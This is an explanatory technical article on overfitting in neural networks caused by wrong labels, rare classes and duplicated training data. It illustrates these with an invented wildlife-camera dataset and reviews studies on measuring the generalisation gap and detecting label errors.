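# Overfitting caused by noisy, imbalanced or duplicated training data, and how to tell it from other failures

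## Overfitting, the generalisation gap and three faults in training data

Overfitting happens when a model matches its training examples closely but does badly on new examples of the same kind. It is common in deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, because a large network has enough adjustable numbers (its parameters, or weights) to reproduce almost any set of labels, even random ones. The cause may lie in the training data (wrong labels, classes with very few examples, or duplicated records) just as easily as in the size of the network, which people usually suspect.

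An invented dataset illustrates these faults. The wardens of a nature reserve have 12,000 photographs from automatic cameras, each with one label naming the animal. They keep 10,000 for training: 5,000 of deer, 2,600 of foxes, 1,500 of badgers, 850 of domestic cats and 50 of wildcats. They want a network that can name the animal in unlabelled photographs.

### Training, testing and the gap

For each photograph, the network outputs a probability for each of the five species. A loss function turns that output and the label into one number, which is large when the two disagree. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the recorded species. It is about 0.1 if the network gives that species 90%, and about 4.6 if it gives it 1%. Training lowers the average loss in many small steps. At each step, the algorithm takes a small subset of the data (a mini-batch)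 and adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss on that subset (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026, *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*). One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. With mini-batches of 128, an epoch on the wardens' data takes 79 steps. Training often runs for many epochs, so each photograph affects the weights many times, whether its label is right or wrong.

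The wardens don't train on the other 2,000 photographs. They use 1,000 of them, the validation set, to choose between networks and settings and to decide when to stop training. Because those choices gradually adapt to the validation photographs, the wardens don't use the last 1,000, the test set, until the choices are final.

Training works on one quantity and the wardens care about another. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, define the two as

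$$\hat L_n(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)\qquad\text{and}\qquad L(f)=\mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)].$$

The empirical risk, on the left, is the average loss over the $n$ training examples. The expected (or population) risk, on the right, is the average loss over everything the cameras might photograph. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, both risks are error rates. Nobody can compute the expected risk, but the average loss on the test set estimates it, provided the test photographs come from the same source as future ones and had no influence on training.

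The generalisation gap is a model's error (or loss) on new data minus its error (or loss) on the training data, measured at the same moment. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, use the absolute value of this difference and point out that it doesn't show whether either error is low. A network with 5% error on new photographs and 0% on its training photographs is more useful than one with 31% and 30%, even though its gap is five points rather than one.

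In *Do we train on test data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) trained six image networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten classes. All six had enough capacity to memorise the whole training set, yet their test errors were between 3.6% and 5.9%, or between 4.0% and 6.4% after Barz and Denzler replaced the test images that had copies in the training set. Noisy labels can make the gap much larger without making a network worse at classifying images. Suppose one label in five is wrong at random in both the training and test sets. A network that reproduces every training label has a training error of zero, but no predictor can get below about 20% error against the test labels. The gap is then at least about 20 points, even if the network classifies nearly every new image correctly.

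A model's capacity is how complicated a function it can fit, which depends on both its size and its training. In the textbook picture, test error follows a U-shaped curve as capacity increases. A model with too little capacity underfits, making errors on both training data and new data. Test error falls as capacity increases, then rises when the model starts to reproduce chance patterns in its training data. The interpolation threshold is the point at which the model can first fit every training label, including the wrong ones. Beyond this threshold, the textbook picture often fails because test error can fall a second time, which is called "double descent".

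### Four parts of the test error

Take four predictors: $f^*$, the best possible one; $f_{\mathcal F}$, the best that the chosen network can express; $\hat f$, the one in that class with the lowest training loss; and $f_A$, the one that training actually produced. Then

$$L(f_A)=\underbrace{L(f^*)}_{\text{Bayes}}+\underbrace{L(f_{\mathcal F})-L(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{L(\hat f)-L(f_{\mathcal F})}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{L(f_A)-L(\hat f)}_{\text{optimisation}}.$$

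The Bayes error is what remains for a perfect predictor, because some photographs show only a tail behind a tree. Approximation error is the price of a network that cannot express the right rule. Estimation error arises because the lowest loss on 10,000 particular photographs is not the lowest loss in general, and overfitting belongs here. Optimisation error comes from stopping somewhere other than the minimum. It can be negative: if the exact minimiser fits wrong labels, a network that halts early may well be better. (Conventions differ a little. Sterkenburg and colleagues count the Bayes error as part of the approximation error.)

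According to the thesis *Stochastic, Distributed and Federated Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017), a richer class of functions lowers the approximation error but can raise the estimation error, while more data lowers the estimation error. Jiao and colleagues turn this trade-off into a bound on the excess risk, which is the model's risk minus the Bayes risk. The excess risk is at most the sum of the approximation error, the optimisation error (the amount by which the training loss exceeds its minimum) and twice the largest difference between empirical and expected risk across the class. If the class can fit any labels at all, this largest difference is huge and the bound is nearly useless, so theory of this kind cannot settle whether a particular large network has overfitted.

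It also assumes that the training examples are representative of the data the model will face. If they are not, $\hat f$ minimises the average loss over the wrong distribution. The resulting error still counts as estimation error, but part of it may not shrink however many more examples are collected from the same source.

### Wrong labels

Label noise means training labels that differ from the true class. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) attributes it to human error, ambiguous data and automatic labelling, and notes that even standard image benchmarks such as CIFAR and ImageNet contain it. The most important property of label noise is what the chance of a mistake depends on. The definitions below follow *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026), with $y$ for the true class,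 $\tilde y$ for the recorded label and $K$ for the number of classes.

**Symmetric noise** replaces a label with probability $\delta$, and every wrong class is equally likely:

$$P(\tilde y=j\mid y=i)=1-\delta\ \text{ if } j=i,\qquad \frac{\delta}{K-1}\ \text{ if } j\neq i.$$

A bug in the wardens' database replaces one label in five with a different species chosen at random, so a deer has a 5% chance of being labelled as each of the other four species. Some researchers instead draw the replacement from all $K$ classes, including the true one. A nominal error rate of $\delta$ then gives an actual rate of only $\delta(K-1)/K$ (Baygorrea and Gomes, 2026, *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*), so a nominal 20% would be 16% here.

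Symmetric noise leaves the right answer where it was. If a photograph shows species $k$ with probability $p_k$, its noisy label is $k$ with probability

$$\left(1-\frac{\delta K}{K-1}\right)p_k+\frac{\delta}{K-1}.$$

The noise multiplies every species' probability by the same factor and adds the same constant, so the most probable species stays the most probable as long as $\delta<(K-1)/K$, which is 80% for five species. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) uses this to prove that a family of training objectives tolerates such noise. *Label Noise* (2024) calls the property immunity, meaning that a learner can ignore the noise and still learn the right classifier, given enough data. Above the limit, the order of the probabilities reverses. When Baygorrea and Gomes gave every image of a handwritten digit a wrong label, test accuracy fell to 0.5%,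 far below the 10% expected from random guessing.

This holds only given enough data. In the reserve, about 500 photographs, 5% of the 9,950 that show other animals, are mislabelled "wildcat", while 40 photographs of wildcats keep the correct label. More than nine in ten photographs labelled "wildcat" therefore show something else. These errors don't change the target, but a network that fits the labels one by one will have a large estimation error.

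**Class-dependent noise** (also "class-conditional" or "asymmetric") has an error rate that varies with the true class, so a table of probabilities $T_{ij}=P(\tilde y=j\mid y=i)$ describes it completely. Suppose volunteers label 60% of wildcats "domestic cat". The most probable label for even a clear photograph of a wildcat is then wrong, and collecting more photographs labelled by the same volunteers would not correct this. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) calls noise "class-preserving" if, for every input, the most probable noisy label is also the most probable true class. The best predictor for the noisy labels is also the best for the clean ones if and only if this condition holds. A lower error rate does not guarantee it. If the volunteers mislabel 30% of wildcats and no domestic cats, the most probable label for a clear photograph of a wildcat is correct. But a blurred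 animal that is a wildcat with probability 0.6 and a domestic cat otherwise gets the label "wildcat" with probability only 0.42, so its most probable label is "domestic cat".

**Input-dependent noise** (or "instance-dependent") depends on the individual example as well as its true class, and is written $P(\tilde y\mid x,y)$. The volunteers, for example, mistake badgers for cats at dusk but not by day. Islam and colleagues deliberately produce such errors by degrading images and having a pool of classifiers label them. At low contrast, a dog's fur and snout disappear and it can pass for a black cat; speckle closes the open top of a handwritten 4 until it looks like a 9. A network can learn the pattern in these errors and apply it to new photographs. If the same volunteers labelled the test set, the generalisation gap may look small even though the network labels every badger at dusk a cat.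 Noise in the test labels therefore makes the measured gap unreliable, and if the noise is random, it also raises the Bayes error against those labels.

### Rare classes

Class imbalance means that some classes have far fewer training examples than others. The usual measure is the imbalance ratio, which is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. In the reserve, this is 5,000/50 = 100. *Mini-batch Sampling Strategies for Long-Tailed Image Classification* (Yuan, 2026) cites real datasets with ratios from 10 to over 1,000. Class sizes often decrease gradually from a few large classes to many small ones, and such a dataset is called "long-tailed".

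Estimation error is the obvious danger, since the model has to learn what wildcats look like from 50 photographs, perhaps of three or four individuals. Optimisation suffers too, because many mini-batches contain no images of the rare class. In Yuan's experiments on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, with 500 images in the largest class and 5 in the smallest, the smallest class is missing from about 94% of mini-batches of 128. Wildcats, with 50 images in 10,000, would be missing from about 53% of mini-batches that size.

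Even the predictor with the lowest possible error would miss some wildcats, though. *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification* (Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué, 2026) starts from the rule with the lowest overall error for two classes. This rule picks the rare class only when the evidence for it exceeds the ratio of the common class's frequency to the rare one's. Domestic cats outnumber wildcats by 17 to 1, so a photograph that is ten times as typical of a wildcat as of a domestic cat still shows a domestic cat with probability 17/27, or 63%. A network that misses a wildcat in such a photograph need not have overfitted. It may be minimising average error, and ignoring wildcats altogether would raise that error by only half a percentage point. Whether imbalance is a fault therefore depends on what the wardens want to know.

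### Duplicates

A duplicate is a record that appears more than once, exactly or nearly so. Barz and Denzler searched CIFAR by hand and distinguished exact duplicates (almost all pixels the same), near-duplicates (the same shot processed differently, such as with a shift in colour) and "very similar" images, whose differences show only at a second glance. The reserve has all three: a file somebody uploaded twice, a brightened copy, and 400 frames of one fox asleep in front of a camera.

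The effect of duplicates depends on where the copies are, and *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) sorts them on that basis. Inside the training set, the sleeping fox supplies 400 of the 2,600 fox photographs, and so about 15% of the average loss on foxes, but those 400 add hardly more information than a single frame, so the estimation error is that of a smaller sample. If copies are in both the training and test data, the model's true error need not change, but the test error underestimates it. Barz and Denzler found such copies for 3.3% of the test images in CIFAR-10 and 10% in CIFAR-100. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) reports 831 training images in ImageNet that are exact copies of validation images but have different labels, so they are also a case of label noise.

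### Blaming the data, blaming the capacity

Blaming the data for a failure means claiming that better data would have prevented it. Let $\mathrm{Err}(S,c)$ be the error, on a fixed and correctly labelled test set, of a model with capacity $c$ after training on the dataset $S$. Suppose the model fits $S$ well but its test error exceeds some tolerable level $\tau$. The overfitting is *data-caused* if repairing the data, with the model and training unchanged, gives a dataset $S'$ for which $\mathrm{Err}(S',c)\le\tau$. It is *capacity-caused* if changing the capacity to some $c'$, with the data unchanged, gives $\mathrm{Err}(S,c')\le\tau$. This change may be an increase, because beyond the interpolation threshold a larger model sometimes does better.

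Faulty data and an oversized network can both contribute to one failure. Suppose the wardens tolerate 10% error and their network has 18%. With corrected labels the same network reaches 7%, and a smaller network trained on the uncorrected labels reaches 9%. Either change brings the error within tolerance, so it makes little sense to call only one of them the cause. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) gives a formula in which overfitting likewise depends on both the network and the data. It models the lowest validation loss that a network reaches, with separate terms for too little capacity, too little training and overfitting. The overfitting term is proportional to $N^{p}/D^{q}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of distinct training examples, and $p$ and $q$ are positive constants fitted to experiments. Dividing $N$ by $2^{1/p}$ halves the term, and so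 does multiplying $D$ by $2^{1/q}$, but shrinking the network also increases the capacity term. The formula has no separate term for wrong labels, so it covers the quantity of data much better than its quality.

Some failures have a single cause. If volunteers label 60% of wildcats as domestic cats, changing the network's size will not fix the error, and only new labels will help. If the labels are right and the photographs varied, but the network still fits the background of each picture, the data needs no repair and a change of capacity may be enough. Sometimes neither correcting the data nor changing capacity is enough alone, because both are necessary or because the failure has another cause, such as new cameras with a different lens.

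A repair has to correct the whole fault. *Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* (Chakarov, Nori and colleagues, 2016) describes a programmer whose classifier mistakes a car for an animal because a script labelled all five cars in the training set "animal". When she corrects one label and retrains, the classifier still makes the same mistake. The prediction changes only when she corrects several labels together. The kind of repair also matters because it can change the size of the dataset. Correcting labels keeps the dataset the same size, deleting the suspect photographs shrinks it, and adding photographs of wildcats enlarges it.

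When both counterfactuals hold, it is useful to compare how much error each change removes. *MD tree* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines the "room for improvement" of a suspected cause as the validation error removed by varying that factor alone, up to a practical limit. The paper applies this measure to model size, quantity of data and optimiser settings, and counts size as a failure only when the model is too small. The same subtraction works for a repaired dataset or a model that is too large. In the wardens' case, it gives 11 points for the labels and 9 for the capacity. These cannot be added, because they sum to 20 and the network had only 18 points of error that could be removed.

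## Measuring the generalisation gap during training

At the end of each epoch, the wardens measure the generalisation gap by running the network, with its weights fixed, on the training photographs and the 1,000 validation photographs. They calculate one gap for error and another for loss. A fixed random sample of about 1,000 training photographs is usually enough instead of the full training set.

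### Error and loss

The gaps in loss and accuracy can move quite differently. *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026) reports a short run in which training loss fell from 1.81 to 0.16. Validation loss reached its lowest range around epochs 4 to 6 and then rose to 1.13, but validation accuracy fell only from 74.77% to 73.60% between epochs 6 and 9. The loss alone would therefore suggest a much larger decline in performance than the accuracy does.

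Validation loss can rise even while accuracy improves, because only loss depends on how confident the network is. Suppose that after epoch 5 the wardens' network gets 800 of the 1,000 validation photographs right. It gives the recorded species a probability of 80% on each of those and 20% on each of the other 200, so the average loss is 0.50. By epoch 15 it gets 820 right, giving the recorded species 98% on each, but gives it only 1% on each of the remaining 180. The error has fallen from 20% to 18%, but the loss has risen to 0.85, almost all of it from the 180 mistakes.

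Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, split cross-entropy into calibration error, which is general over- or underconfidence, and refinement error, which is a failure to tell the classes apart. They give theoretical and experimental evidence that the two reach their minimums at different epochs, so the epoch with the lowest validation loss is best for neither. They propose picking the epoch with the lowest refinement error and correcting the confidence afterwards. The wardens can apply the same idea as a check by dividing all the network's raw scores by one constant, chosen on validation data to minimise the loss. This doesn't change any predicted class. If the rise in validation loss disappears, it was mostly due to overconfidence.

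Language models show the effect on a larger scale. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025), models that predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time kept improving on other tasks after their validation loss had started to rise. One model had a billion parameters and made 64 passes over 1.5 billion distinct tokens. A multiple-choice score depends only on whether the right option has a lower loss than the wrong ones, so it can improve even if the loss on every option goes up. Code generation scores did eventually fall, but not until after the validation loss had started to rise.

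A rising loss gap is weak evidence that a network has become worse at naming animals. The gap matters more if the wardens use the network's probabilities directly, for example to decide which photographs a person should check.

### The training half of the gap

Most training software prints a running training loss, averaged over the mini-batches of the current epoch. This average is a poor estimate of the training loss needed to calculate the gap. Pickler and colleagues point out that predictions logged during an epoch come from weights that are still changing, whereas held-out predictions come from the weights at the end of the epoch. If the loss is falling quickly, the running average is higher than the training loss of the final weights, so the gap looks too small.

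Dropout and augmentation can make the generalisation gap look smaller than it is. Dropout switches off a random fraction of the network's units at each step, and augmentation randomly crops, flips or recolours the training photographs. Both make the training task harder than the validation task, so the running training loss can be higher than the validation loss, and the apparent gap negative, even in a network that has started to memorise. Switching both off after each epoch and evaluating the training photographs in exactly the same way as the validation photographs corrects this.

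In single-pass training, the model sees each example only once, so the loss on each mini-batch is measured on new data, before the weights update on it. With dropout and augmentation off, the running loss is therefore an unbiased estimate of the current weights' expected risk, as the loss on a test set would be. The difference between validation loss and running loss is then roughly zero however much the model has memorised. Detecting memorisation in such a run requires evaluating earlier batches again. The running loss stops being a reliable estimate of test loss if the data contains duplicates or once a second epoch begins.

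### Wrong labels in the validation set

If the training labels are noisy, the validation labels usually are too, since they tend to come from the same people. Suppose the noise is symmetric with rate $q$ over $K$ classes and is independent of the network's mistakes. Let $e$ be the network's true error. There are two ways for a prediction to count as a mistake:

- The network is right and the label is wrong, which has probability $(1-e)q$.
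- The network is wrong and the label doesn't happen to be the same wrong class, which has probability $e\left(1-\frac{q}{K-1}\right)$.

Adding them gives the measured error:

$$(1-e)q+e\left(1-\frac{q}{K-1}\right)=q+e\left(1-\frac{qK}{K-1}\right).$$

With ten classes, 10% noise and a true error of 5%, the measured error is $0.1+0.05\times(1-1/9)=0.144$, or 14.4%.

If this network has fitted every training label, including the 10% that are wrong, its training error is zero and the measured gap is 14.4 points. With correct validation labels the gap would be 5 points, so the other 9.4 points, nearly two-thirds of the measured gap, come from wrong validation labels. If the wardens also corrected the training labels for evaluation, without retraining the network, the gap would be −5 points. The network reproduces the wrong training labels, so its error against the true classes is 10% on the training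 images and 5% on new ones.

The wardens can solve the formula for $e$ to estimate the true error, but the result is only as accurate as their value for $q$. If they believed the noise rate was 9%, they would calculate a true error of about 6% instead of 5% from the same 14.4%.

Choosing between checkpoints (saved versions of the network) doesn't require knowing $q$. The measured error rises with the true error as long as $q<(K-1)/K$, so the checkpoint with the lowest measured error also has the lowest true error, apart from chance variation in a finite validation set. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* derives the same formula and uses it to justify stopping training when accuracy on noisy validation labels stops improving. Its theory supports this rule only for symmetric noise, but the rule also worked well in its experiments with asymmetric noise.

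In *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) prove that a perfect classifier still has the highest accuracy on noisy labels under class-dependent noise, provided each class keeps its correct label more often than it receives any particular wrong one. That accuracy is one minus the noise rate. They also show that, with 1,000 noisy validation examples, there is a 99% probability that the measured accuracy does not overstate the long-run accuracy on noisy labels by more than 4.8 points. This bound applies to a single classifier chosen without using those examples.

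Their result doesn't guarantee the right order among imperfect networks. If volunteers label 30% of wildcats as domestic cats, calling a wildcat a domestic cat raises the expected number of measured mistakes by only 0.4 (from 0.3 to 0.7), while calling a correctly labelled deer a fox raises it by 1. A network that makes two mistakes of the first kind therefore scores better than one that makes a single mistake of the second. In *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021), the ranking of two models on a validation set with 40% wrong labels depended strongly on how the label errors had arisen. Relabelling a prioritised 10% of the set reduced the bias.

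The formula also gives an estimate of the noise rate when the network is good. If $e$ is small, the share of held-out labels that differ from the predictions is only slightly above $q$. On CIFAR-10, *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) found that this share exceeded $q$ by 0.6 to 3.9 percentage points. When the held-out images contained random pixel noise, the excess grew to between 13 and 19 points, although the training labels were the same, because the network made more real mistakes.

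*Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels* (2019) instead assumes that a network that has fitted noisy labels reproduces the same noise on new images, so that $e=q$. The noise rate can then be calculated from the measured error, which would be 18.9% for $q=0.1$ and ten classes. This estimate depends entirely on the assumption. For the network above, which has a measured error of 14.4%, it would give a noise rate of about 7.5% instead of 10%.

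### Label errors in standard test sets

Standard benchmarks also contain wrong test labels. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) searched for label errors in ten widely used image, text and audio datasets. An algorithm flagged labels that a trained model's predictions contradicted, and five crowd workers reviewed each flagged example, or a random sample of them in the two largest datasets. A label counted as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with it. About half of the flagged labels were wrong. The estimated error rate averaged 3.3% across the datasets, ranging from 0.15% for MNIST to 10.1% for QuickDraw. It was 0.54% for CIFAR-10, 5.85% for CIFAR-100 and 5.83% for the ImageNet validation set. These rates are lower bounds because nobody checked the labels that the algorithm did not flag.

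The bound was far too low for ImageNet. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators labelled all 50,000 validation images from scratch, with suggestions from models. About 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images showed objects from several classes, and 3.8% showed nothing from any ImageNet class.

Even this rate depends on who does the relabelling. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) reports 11.1% wrong labels under the new annotation and 15.7% under an older one from 2020. The two annotations agree for only 86% of images on whether the original label is right. CIFAR-10 is much cleaner. The most common answer among about 50 people differs from the label for 0.8% of its test images.

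These errors are not independent of the models' mistakes, so the formula above doesn't apply to them as it stands. Guo ran 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet labels and looked at the 1,892 images for which none of them predicted the label. Of those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label. This is weak evidence of dependence, because good classifiers would also contradict labels that were wrong at random. The stronger evidence is that, by Guo's figures, only about a fifth of all the wrong labels are in this group. For each of the other four-fifths, at least one classifier predicted the same wrong label, which would almost never happen with 1,000 classes and symmetric noise.

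The effect on a single network is large. The predictions of ResNet-50, a common image network, differ from the original label on about a quarter of the images, and 28% of those labels are wrong. Wrong labels therefore account for about 7 percentage points of its measured error, whereas independent noise would have contributed 11. On another 4% or so of images, ResNet-50 reproduces a wrong label and is scored as correct.

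Mislabelled test images may favour large networks. Northcutt and colleagues found that higher-capacity models matched the original labels on these images more often, but did worse on the same images once the labels were corrected. At the benchmarks' actual error rates, correcting the labels didn't change the ranking of models. But if the share of mislabelled test images in ImageNet had been 6% higher, ResNet-18 would have beaten the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels. Someone comparing networks on noisy test labels could therefore overestimate the benefit of extra capacity, because part of the improvement comes from reproducing the annotators' errors.

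When Volkov and colleagues rescored models using corrected ImageNet labels, the best network trained on ImageNet labels went from 91.33% to 91.38%, while GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, went from 72.5% to 77.6%. Not all of the difference comes from corrected mistakes, because the new scoring also accepts any valid label for an image with several objects.

Tests for language models contain wrong answers too. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) found that 81% of the items flagged by a statistical method were mislabelled or subjective, against 3% of the others. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) found answer keys in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, that treat percentage growth as linear. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised examples from fifteen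 benchmarks and found that label errors had obscured leading models' continued failures on simple problems.

A second labeller can show how much of the measured error comes from the labels. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), disagreement between two labellers explained only 11% of a model's mistakes; the labellers agreed on the other 89%.

### Too few examples of a rare class

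The wardens can learn almost nothing about wildcats from an overall gap, so they also want a gap for each species. The usual measure is recall, the share of a species' photographs that the network classifies correctly. But if wildcats are as rare in the validation set as in the training set, only about five of its 1,000 photographs show one.

Even 50 validation wildcats would give only a rough estimate of the gap. Suppose the network has a recall of 100% on the training wildcats and 70% on those 50. The standard error of the validation recall is $\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/50}=0.065$, so the 95% interval extends about 13 points either way, and the gap of 30 points could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 43. To halve that uncertainty, the wardens would need 200 wildcats. For 500 deer at 95% recall, the interval extends only 2 points either way. If many of the photographs are near-duplicates, the real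 uncertainty is larger than calculated here.

The simple interval fails altogether with five wildcats. If the network gets all five right, the interval has zero width, as if the recall were certainly 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that, of the methods it compared, only Bayesian intervals and the Wilson interval came close to their stated reliability in small samples. The Wilson interval allows for error rates other than the observed one, so for five out of five it runs from 57% to 100%.

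Noisy labels distort the measured results even more for a rare class such as "wildcat". If one label in five is wrong at random, most photographs labelled "wildcat" in both the training and validation sets show something else, so even a perfect network would have a measured recall of only about 7% for that class. The overall formula can't correct this, because it averages over all classes.

### Disagreement between two networks

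Sometimes the wardens have plenty of new photographs and no labels for them. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that one can estimate a network's test error by training it twice and counting how often the two versions disagree on unlabelled data. The versions used the same training set and settings, and differed only in their random starting weights or the order of the examples. Two networks that each have an error of 10% could disagree on anything from 0% to 20% of the images. But on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of house-number photographs, the test error was typically 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement, or 0.9 to 1 times when the two versions trained on separate data. Since these networks had nearly zero training error, the disagreement also estimated their generalisation gap.

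To explain this, let $p_k$ be the share of many hypothetical training runs that predict class $k$ for a given image, and let $\eta_k$ be the probability that the label is $k$. Two runs disagree with probability $1-\sum_k p_k^2$, and a single run is wrong with probability $1-\sum_k p_k\eta_k$. These are equal if $p_k=\eta_k$ for every class. Jiang and colleagues prove that a weaker condition is enough, namely that the runs are well calibrated as a group. This means that whenever a share $p$ of the runs predicts a class, that class is correct a share $p$ of the time, on average over images and classes.

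Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that this is circular, because checking calibration on new data requires labels, and with labels one could measure the error directly. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration got worse on images where the networks disagreed more, and worse still on images from a different source. Test error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, so that relationship held up better than the calibration-based explanation for it.

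Label noise is a more serious problem. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) shows that disagreement tracks excess risk rather than total error. On an artificial task with a Bayes error of 15%, copies of a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) disagreed on only 1.4% of new inputs, but their test error was 15.4%. The forest had fitted its noisy training labels, but they hardly affected its predictions on new inputs. Copies of a nearest-neighbour rule, which uses the label of the closest training example, disagreed on 30% of inputs and had an error of 27%. Their predictions vary about as much as the labels do, and the original equality between disagreement and test error roughly holds.

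For someone who cares about the true classes, this may be an advantage. Under the symmetric noise described earlier, with unambiguous images, excess risk is the measured error minus $q$, or $e(1-qK/(K-1))$, so it doesn't include the mistakes in the validation labels. But if both networks have learned the same error, such as the volunteers' mistake about badgers at dusk, measuring their disagreement won't reveal it. Comparing versions trained on the same set also leaves out any variation that a different sample of photographs would have produced.

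### The log-alignment ratio

Another signal needs no held-out data at all. Shehper and Vaswani (2026), in *A Training-Time Diagnostic for Generalization via the Log-Alignment Ratio*, compute it from one weight matrix and the vectors that enter it. In a language model they use the unembedding matrix, the last one, which turns the model's internal vector into a score for every token. For a matrix $W$ with $n$ inputs and a batch of input vectors $X$, the log-alignment ratio is

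$$\mathrm{LAR}=\log_n\frac{\lVert WX\rVert}{\lVert W\rVert\,\lVert X\rVert}=1+\frac12\log_n\sum_i p_i q_i,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the root mean square of the entries. The second form comes from splitting $W$ into independent directions (its singular directions). Here $p_i$ is the share of the matrix's squared size in direction $i$, and $q_i$ (unrelated to the noise rate) is the share of the inputs' squared size in the same direction. The ratio is about 0.5 when weights and inputs are unrelated, as at the start of training, and 1 when both lie along one direction. If both are confined to the same $k$ directions, with the weights spread evenly over them, it equals $1-\frac12\log_n k$. With $n=128$, a ratio of 0.65 corresponds to about 30 directions and 0.72 to about 15.

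The idea is that a model that generalises relies on a few shared directions, while one that memorises many separate examples needs more directions. Shehper and Vaswani first tested this on twelve small algebra tasks, such as addition modulo 97. Small models often memorise the training half of such a task and only much later learn to solve the other half, a delay known as "grokking". Grokking occurred reliably on eight of the twelve tasks. The ratio was lower when a model had just memorised the training half than after it had learned to generalise. It ended above 0.65 in models that learned to generalise and at or below 0.65 in those that didn't.

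In the larger test, Shehper and Vaswani trained ten language models, each with 3 billion parameters, on datasets of 200 million, 400 million, 800 million, 1.6 billion and 100 billion tokens. They trained one model on each dataset with the Adam optimiser and another with Muon. Every model processed about 2 billion tokens, which meant about eleven passes through the smallest dataset but only a fiftieth of the largest. The two models trained on the largest dataset therefore never repeated any data, and they served as the baseline. Shehper and Vaswani calculated the gap by subtracting a smoothed running training loss from the validation loss.

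Five of the ten models overfitted, meaning that their validation loss turned upwards. These were the models trained on the two smallest datasets with Adam and the three smallest with Muon. In the baseline runs, the ratio rose to a peak of about 0.68 and then declined slowly. In the overfitting runs it fell much faster, starting before validation loss reached its minimum. Between steps 4,001 and 5,000, for example, it fell by 0.0103 per thousand steps in the 200-million-token run with Adam, compared with 0.0007 in the baseline. The difference between the baseline's ratio and a model's own ratio had a curve similar in shape to that of the generalisation gap.

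This is promising, but it is far from replacing validation data. The comparison needs a second run on a dataset too large to overfit, which somebody with only 10,000 photographs doesn't have. The speed of the ratio's decline might be enough to detect overfitting without a baseline, but Shehper and Vaswani leave that for later work. In one of their runs, with Adam and 800 million tokens, the ratio kept falling faster than in the baseline, yet the model never overfitted within its training budget. They suggest that it was about to, but without a longer run, the falling ratio could equally be a false alarm.

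A fixed threshold wouldn't work either, because the peak fell to about 0.56 in models that used the same matrix for input and output. The evidence is also correlational, since nobody has tried to prevent overfitting by keeping the ratio high. All the overfitting in the large runs came from repeating a small dataset, so those runs don't show how the ratio responds to wrong labels or rare classes.

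## How networks come to fit wrong labels

### Training on random labels

Large networks can fit labels that have nothing to do with the images. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by replacing every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random class. Each image kept its random label throughout training, and they used the same networks and settings as with the true labels.

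| Network | Weights | Training / test accuracy, true labels | Training / test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 100% / 85.8% | 100% / 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 100% / 76.1% | 99.8% / 9.9% |
| Three plain hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100% / 52.4% | 100% / 10.5% |
| One plain hidden layer | 1.21 million | 100% / 50.5% | 99.3% / 10.6% |

Networks trained on CIFAR-10 with random labels reached almost perfect training accuracy, but their test accuracy was no better than guessing among the ten classes. Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. The networks also fitted images of random pixels, and began to do so sooner than with random labels on real photographs, perhaps because random images differ more from one another. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images and 1,000 classes,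 a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels, with settings chosen for the true labels. When only some of the CIFAR-10 labels were random, the networks still fitted all the labels, and test error rose steadily as the share of random labels increased.

Regularisation, which is anything added to training to discourage complicated fits, made surprisingly little difference here. With weight decay, which penalises large weights, Inception still fitted every random label in CIFAR-10, although AlexNet failed to converge. With random cropping, or with flips and rotations, Inception still fitted more than 99% of them after longer training. On ImageNet, training accuracy on random labels was still 91% with both dropout and weight decay.

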